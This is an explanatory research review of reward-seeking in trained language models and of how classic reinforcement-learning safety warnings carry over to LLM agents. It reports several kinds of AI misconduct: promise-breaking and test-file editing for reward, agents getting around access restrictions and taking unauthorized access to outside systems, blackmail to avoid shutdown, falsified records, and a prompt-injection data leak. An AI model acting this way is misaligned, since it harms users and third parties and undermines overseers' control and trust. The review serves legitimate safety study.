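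Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model its new beliefs through further training on made-up documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. In one fictional transcript of a staff meeting, OpenAI's leadership calls double quotation marks a commitment. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

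Each model learned about two parties with opposite preferences. In one pairing, one copy of the model learned that the grader liked list comprehensions, Python's compact syntax for building lists, while users liked ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers used opposite preferences because, earlier, a model taught only one party's preference had assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

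For a feature f, such as comprehensions, the measure is

Grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. To combine features with very different starting rates, the researchers also calculated the gap in log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70 and one from 50% to 60% as only 0.41, because a rate already close to 100% has little room to rise.

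### What happened as o3 trained

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from an o3 training run that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. Combining three features, six pairs of parties and two directions gave 36 retrained models for each checkpoint. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

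On average, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whichever party opposed it. When neither party was the grader, the strength of their preference for one over the other changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just been better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have grown stronger too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less consistent on ordinary agent tasks and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

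There is no right choice of quotation marks, so the next experiment tested honesty instead. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

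| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They made it honest, but only when they said that the grader wanted honesty. When they said that the leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't, the model still broke its promise. The pattern was similar in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

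These results are hard to explain with habits alone, because the model couldn't have learned in earlier training which quotation marks a fictional grader preferred, or that the grader's wishes had been reversed. It had to base its choice on a new belief about the grader. On these tasks, the late checkpoint was therefore reward-seeking to a substantial degree. A high score may still not have been its final aim, since a model that pursued high scores only to protect some other goal would behave the same way.

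It also doesn't establish that the released version of o3 was like this, because that version had safety training. The documents may also have made the other side unusually weak, since a company's leadership rarely has strong views about quotation marks. The model may have found it more plausible that an automatic grader would have them. That could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew during training.

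Evidence from Anthropic's models points the same way but is less direct. In training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 where the prompt didn't mention grading, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs about 5% of the time that the model was aware of a grader. Awareness alone isn't reward-seeking, since a student can know that an exam is being marked and still answer honestly. A result from Claude Fable 5 is stronger because it connects awareness to behaviour. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

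### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

To check the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it rated the user-pleasing model as slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that model's training than to the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader. They may be right, but the method still partly failed on the most important comparison, user against grader.

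A second check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat at programming. Both had learned to edit the test files. The table shows their average gaps for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Grader gap before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures fit the impression Redwood's researchers had formed independently, that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the cheating more deeply than Kimi did. The documents didn't mention test files, so a model that had learned only to edit those files had no reason to change its loops. Training that rewarded reward hacking had apparently also produced reward-seeking.

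As a check on the method, though, this is partly circular, because it supports the method only if we assume that these cheating models were reward-seeking, which is what the method was meant to test. The three models with known aims are a cleaner test, but those aims came from a small amount of supervised training and may have been shallower than any produced by long training on reward.

### No effect in Olmo 3

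The o3 result came from one training run at one company, and outsiders can't examine the checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, so anyone can compare them. The effect didn't appear. vigji did the work during an AI safety course, posted the result on December 4, and released the code, documents and output of every test.

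There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- **The training.** Olmo's reward training may have been too short or too narrow to make thinking about graders worthwhile. OpenAI has not published the details of the o3 run, so nobody outside can compare the two directly.
- **The model.** A less capable model may not connect a fact it has read about graders with the program it is writing. Even in the original study, models sometimes recalled the new facts when asked about them but didn't use them in a task.
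- **The documents.** Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it.
- **The original result.** Something peculiar to o3's training could have caused the rise, in which case it wouldn't be a general effect of training on reward.

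vigji released adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, while the o3 experiment retrained all the weights. This difference probably matters less, because the original study also used adapters for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi, and found large effects in gpt-oss-120b.

The failed replication is good evidence that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, but it is much weaker evidence about o3. A useful next step would be to train a copy of Olmo to cheat, as Redwood did with its models, and apply the same documents to it. If the gap still didn't change, the recipe would probably explain the failed replication.

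### Traits that came from a teacher

Some troubling traits in models come from sources other than reward. Engels and Nanda studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised training after pretraining. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

Finding and deleting the training examples that show a trait often worked surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. For the date confusion and the blackmail, Engels and Nanda traced much of the cause to the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. With certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

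The character account is a natural explanation, because even harmless answers can reveal what sort of assistant wrote them. But Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible explanations, including mild versions of a trait that the filter misses, and their results don't single out this one. The finding weakens the case for blaming reward whenever a model misbehaves. It also suggests that if one model learns to seek reward by being rewarded and then writes training examples for the next, the next model might acquire the tendency without ever receiving a reward.

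### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

Whether reward training spreads a trait depends on how common the trait is and how much reward comes with it. In the simplest case, one weight controls how often a trait appears, for example whether the model thinks about its grader. Let p be the share of attempts with the trait, R₁ their average reward, and R₀ the average reward of the other attempts. REINFORCE then changes the trait's log-odds, on average, by

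α p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts and succeeds in half of those, compared with 40% of the others. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 times α. If it thinks about the grader in only 0.2% of attempts, the change is about 80 times smaller, although the thought is just as useful. A trait can also spread without being useful. If the model happens to think about its grader mostly when it is also working carefully, the careful work raises R₁ and the thought benefits too.

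Suppose training covers many environments. A habit such as checking for off-by-one errors earns reward in one of them, while thinking about the grader helps in all of them. Say a typical habit starts at 1% in its own environment and thinking about the grader starts at 0.01% everywhere. With a single environment, the habit gets a push 100 times as strong. If the developers spread the same number of attempts over 200 environments, each habit gets 1/200 of its former push, while thinking about the grader gets as much as before. Thinking about the grader then gets twice the push of any one habit, and its lead tends to widen because the push grows as a behavior becomes more common. The two pushes are equal at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if thinking about the grader starts out ten times rarer.

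*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD) to replace such toy models with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on real models and several reinforcement learning set-ups.

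In the toy models, training on varied environments favours reward-seeking because that strategy works across them. But reading the instructions carefully and following them also works almost everywhere, and a language model that has learned from human examples starts out doing this far more often than it reasons about graders. Turner made a related point in 2022: broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, but it would select just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks. Under the formula, reward-seeking has an advantage over following instructions only where it earns more reward, mainly where the grader rewards something the user didn't ask for. Developers reduce that advantage each time they fix a fault in a grader.

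Variety in training could explain the difference between o3 and Olmo if it favours reward-seeking and if OpenAI's training was more varied. Outsiders can't check the second condition, but they can test the first by giving two copies of Olmo the same amount of reward training, one in a few environments and the other in many, and comparing their grader gaps.

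## Which safety warnings drawn from reinforcement learning agents have held?

Before language-model agents existed, researchers predicted several dangers from learning agents, including reward-seeking. Reward hacking, which earlier agents showed in boat-racing games, has clearly carried over to language-model agents, which do it with test suites. Researchers also warned that an agent might cause damage on the way to its goal, make mistakes while exploring, resist being switched off and pursue power.

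Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain several of these warnings in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built tests for them in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, each on a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells. The agent receives a reward, and a separate score that it never sees measures how well it did what the designers wanted.

### The vase nobody mentioned

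Suppose a robot gets a reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but can't list everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering only one part of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause a lot of disruption for a tiny gain.

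In the Gridworlds version, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, is two steps quicker than pushing it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores:

| What the agent does with the box | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes it aside | 43 | 43 |
| Pushes it into the corner | 45 | 35 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C (an actor-critic method) and Rainbow (an improved DQN). Both learned to get a high reward and ignored whether anyone could move the box back.

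A general penalty for side effects is hard to write. A robot penalized for any difference from the starting state will also try to stop people from changing things. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying something heavy. A penalty for being able to affect its surroundings could lead the robot to smash a vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later.

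The argument assumes that the agent knows only what it learns from its reward. Language models have read a great deal about vases, so they should need less explanation. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models on text versions of the Gridworlds, with no training on the tasks. In the box puzzle, the models' hidden scores averaged 6.4 to 9.5 points below their rewards. Since the largest penalty is 10, even the model with the smallest gap must have left the box stuck in at least 64% of its attempts. But the test was harsh, because the prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves without stating a goal. The models had no way of knowing that anyone cared about the box.

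Evidence from real computers is more useful. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look through some code and work out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. When he came back a few minutes later, the agent was opening browser windows on the machine, which nobody had asked it to do. This did no harm, but the agent would clearly use whatever it could reach.

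Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more serious cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its page-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during one test, and that Anthropic noticed the tip only two months later. Anthropic has since cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

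Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The warning about side effects has still held, but the original explanation, that the agent doesn't know what people value, doesn't fit these cases very well. Nobody had told the cleaning robot about the vase, whereas a fee or an access token makes it fairly obvious that someone wants to limit access. These agents needed to respect a restriction even when it got in the way of the task.

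### Exploring without breaking things

An agent can safely learn by random trial in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a lost life, but a cleaning robot that experiments with its mop shouldn't put it in an electrical outlet. Designers of robot helicopters could program an emergency climb for when the machine got too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could program a response to every possible accident in a system as complicated as a power grid. They also noted that avoiding disaster can take little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

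Pretraining provides language models with knowledge of dangers that reinforcement learning agents otherwise learn by trial and error. In one Gridworld, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would destroy it. The reinforcement learning agents A2C and Rainbow both learned the route, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, even though they received their distance from it as an input. The four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested scored between 43.7 and 46.0 without training on the task, close to the estimated maximum of 45.

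The original warning about random exploration largely no longer applies to language-model agents. *Concrete Problems* also remarked that a coherent exploration strategy could do more harm than random moves, and this has held up better. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were exploring, mostly to find out how their scorer worked, and they reached servers that an agent acting at random would not have got near.

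Good priors can also make an agent explore too little. When Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on some of the Gridworlds, rewards rose but hidden scores didn't improve and sometimes fell. They think the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and settled on it before trying a safer one. This is plausible for their boat-racing task, where an agent can earn as much reward by going round the course as by cheating. But it can't fully explain the results where the unsafe route earns more, because even an agent that explored perfectly would choose that route.

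### Would it let us switch it off?

A robot that has to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, the robot has an action in mind that is worth U to a human, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. Its incentive to wait is

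Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. A well-informed human would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and Δ is 5.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and can disappear if the human makes mistakes:

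| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, a robot that thinks its action is probably good should wait only if the human is right at least as often as the robot expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see nothing wrong with this in some cases, such as a self-driving car that doesn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But this reasoning is uncomfortable if AI systems become more reliable than the adults supervising them, or merely think they are.

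*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

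In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent that people sometimes interrupt during training will learn to avoid interruptions. Their answer depends on the learning rule. Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will take the best next action, whatever it actually does, so an interruption that overrides the agent's action doesn't distort what the agent learns about its own choices. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE learn from how the whole episode turned out, so an interruption counts against the actions that led to it. A simple change to the algorithm can sometimes fix this.

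Leike and colleagues tested whether agents learn to avoid being interrupted, using a corridor where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped. An agent that walks straight through scores 42 if it reaches the goal and −100 if it is stopped, or −29 on average. Taking a detour to press a button that disables the interruption guarantees a score of 38. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. This result required a small change to the program so that Rainbow learned from the move the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had chosen.

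Neither result carries over directly to a language-model agent. The off-switch game describes a robot designed to estimate what people want and to treat their decisions as evidence of it. A language model has no built-in quantity U and no rule that makes it calculate Δ. It may still stop and ask, and GPT-5 cheated much less on impossible tests when it could call a human. But whether a model does this depends on its training and instructions, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

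Orseau and Armstrong's result concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted. If the agent's weights are fixed, stopping it doesn't change them. The result could still matter during training with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. If a run counts as a failure when a person stops it, the update makes the actions before the stop less probable, and one of those actions may have been asking for permission. A model could also pick up resistance to shutdown in pretraining, by reading about machines that resist it, even if nobody has ever interrupted the model. The theory doesn't cover that possibility.

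In the text version of the corridor test, one Qwen model scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum, and seemed willing to be interrupted. However, its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. After being stopped there, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.9, near the −50 of an agent that never reaches the goal, so its score is little evidence of how it responds to interruption.

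Tests in realistic settings were more worrying. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it learned from emails that it was about to be shut down. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, and similar behavior by other companies' models. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals.

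This looks like the coffee robot's reasoning, but Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If so, resistance to shutdown isn't an unavoidable result of having a goal. The evidence for this is weaker because the blackmail test is famous and newer models may recognize it.

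### Do agents seek power?

The argument about the off switch also applies to money, access and working hardware, which help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all try to get them. Turner and colleagues proved part of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

In a small example of the main idea, an agent stands at a fork. On the left is one room, where someone will switch it off. On the right is a hall with doors to three other rooms. The agent's reward depends only on which room it ends up in. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in six of them and on the right in the other 18, so an optimal agent goes right in three quarters of the assignments, even though none includes a separate reward for survival.

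The power of a position is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the left side averages 1/2, while the best of the three rooms on the right averages 3/4. The theorem applies to environments with this kind of symmetry, where the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. It isn't true by definition, because in one of the paper's examples a move leads to more power but is no more likely to be optimal.

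*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It needs only a decision rule that we can redirect by changing a setting θ. Suppose θ is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses option A if θ is 1 and option B otherwise. The rule has no rewards or plans, but five of its six settings lead to B. If B keeps more possibilities open, most settings lead to what the paper calls power-seeking. A rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

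The main objection is that these results count settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. They pick the rewards, test the result, and may be aiming for the one setting in six that leads to A. A trained network also starts from human text, so it isn't a random draw from all possible policies, and it isn't an optimal policy either. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concedes that real agents aren't optimal and extends the results to policies within a fixed distance of the optimum. This answers only half of the objection, because it doesn't show which policies training is likely to produce.

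Language-model agents are easy to redirect because a new instruction gives them a new goal, and many of the jobs people give them do go better with more access. We could learn much about such an agent from the theorem only if the agent pursued each instruction without regard to anything else. But developers train models to refuse some requests and to respect limits when carrying out others.

The incidents of 2026 fit a modest version of the warning. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The count of four may be incomplete, because an earlier search missed one of them and the later one relied on Claude for its second stage. According to Anthropic,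 the models did not pursue anything beyond the exercise, try to work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. They took access because the task seemed to require it, and there was no sign of any other purpose.

OpenAI's agents went further in July by working together and falsifying some records, but they too sought access to pass their tests. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other cases from 2026 in which agents went against a user's instructions to pursue their own goals, such as protecting another model. The case studies are meant to help developers build tests for such behaviour, so they don't indicate how common it is. Agents have taken power as a means to complete a task, but there is much less evidence that they gather it for general use, which the stronger form of the argument predicts.

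### What the old picture left out

A language-model agent can read what people want, whereas A2C and Rainbow had only their reward to learn from in the Gridworlds. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, one Qwen model averaged −9.1 on the hidden score when its prompt didn't mention a goal, and 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Amodei and colleagues had wanted a way to formalize "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", which now works fairly well as an instruction to a language-model agent.

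An agent can understand a constraint and still break it. In the four security incidents, Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the agents were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Some of the models tried to stop. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but continued the attack.

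Researchers partly foresaw that agents would behave differently in tests. Leike and colleagues warned that a capable agent could pass tests by behaving well only while it was being tested, and compared this with diesel cars that ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. In their own test, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The language models took it whether or not the supervisor was there, so they failed the test without faking good behavior.

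The classical agents needed a signal showing whether the supervisor was present, and experience of both cases, to learn to behave differently when unsupervised. A language model can infer from a task's wording that it is probably being tested, even the first time it sees a test. It can also make the more dangerous mistake of treating a real system as an exercise, as the security incidents show.

Reinforcement learning's picture of an agent offered even less guidance about agents that other people mislead with words. One Gridworld does include an enemy, which predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other. But this enemy can only move the reward, and can't use words to change the agent's goal. A language-model agent receives its user's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same context, and has to work out which to obey.

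In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) got Claude's everyday chat assistant to send a user's full name, employer and answers to security questions to an attacker during a conversation that looked normal. The assistant keeps a summary of the user's past conversations and can also read web pages. Its browsing tool was designed only to read pages, but the assistant chooses which address to request, and that choice can carry information. The assistant leaked the data without having a harmful goal or a faulty reward to exploit. This was one person's attack on their own account, so we can't infer from it how often such attacks succeed.
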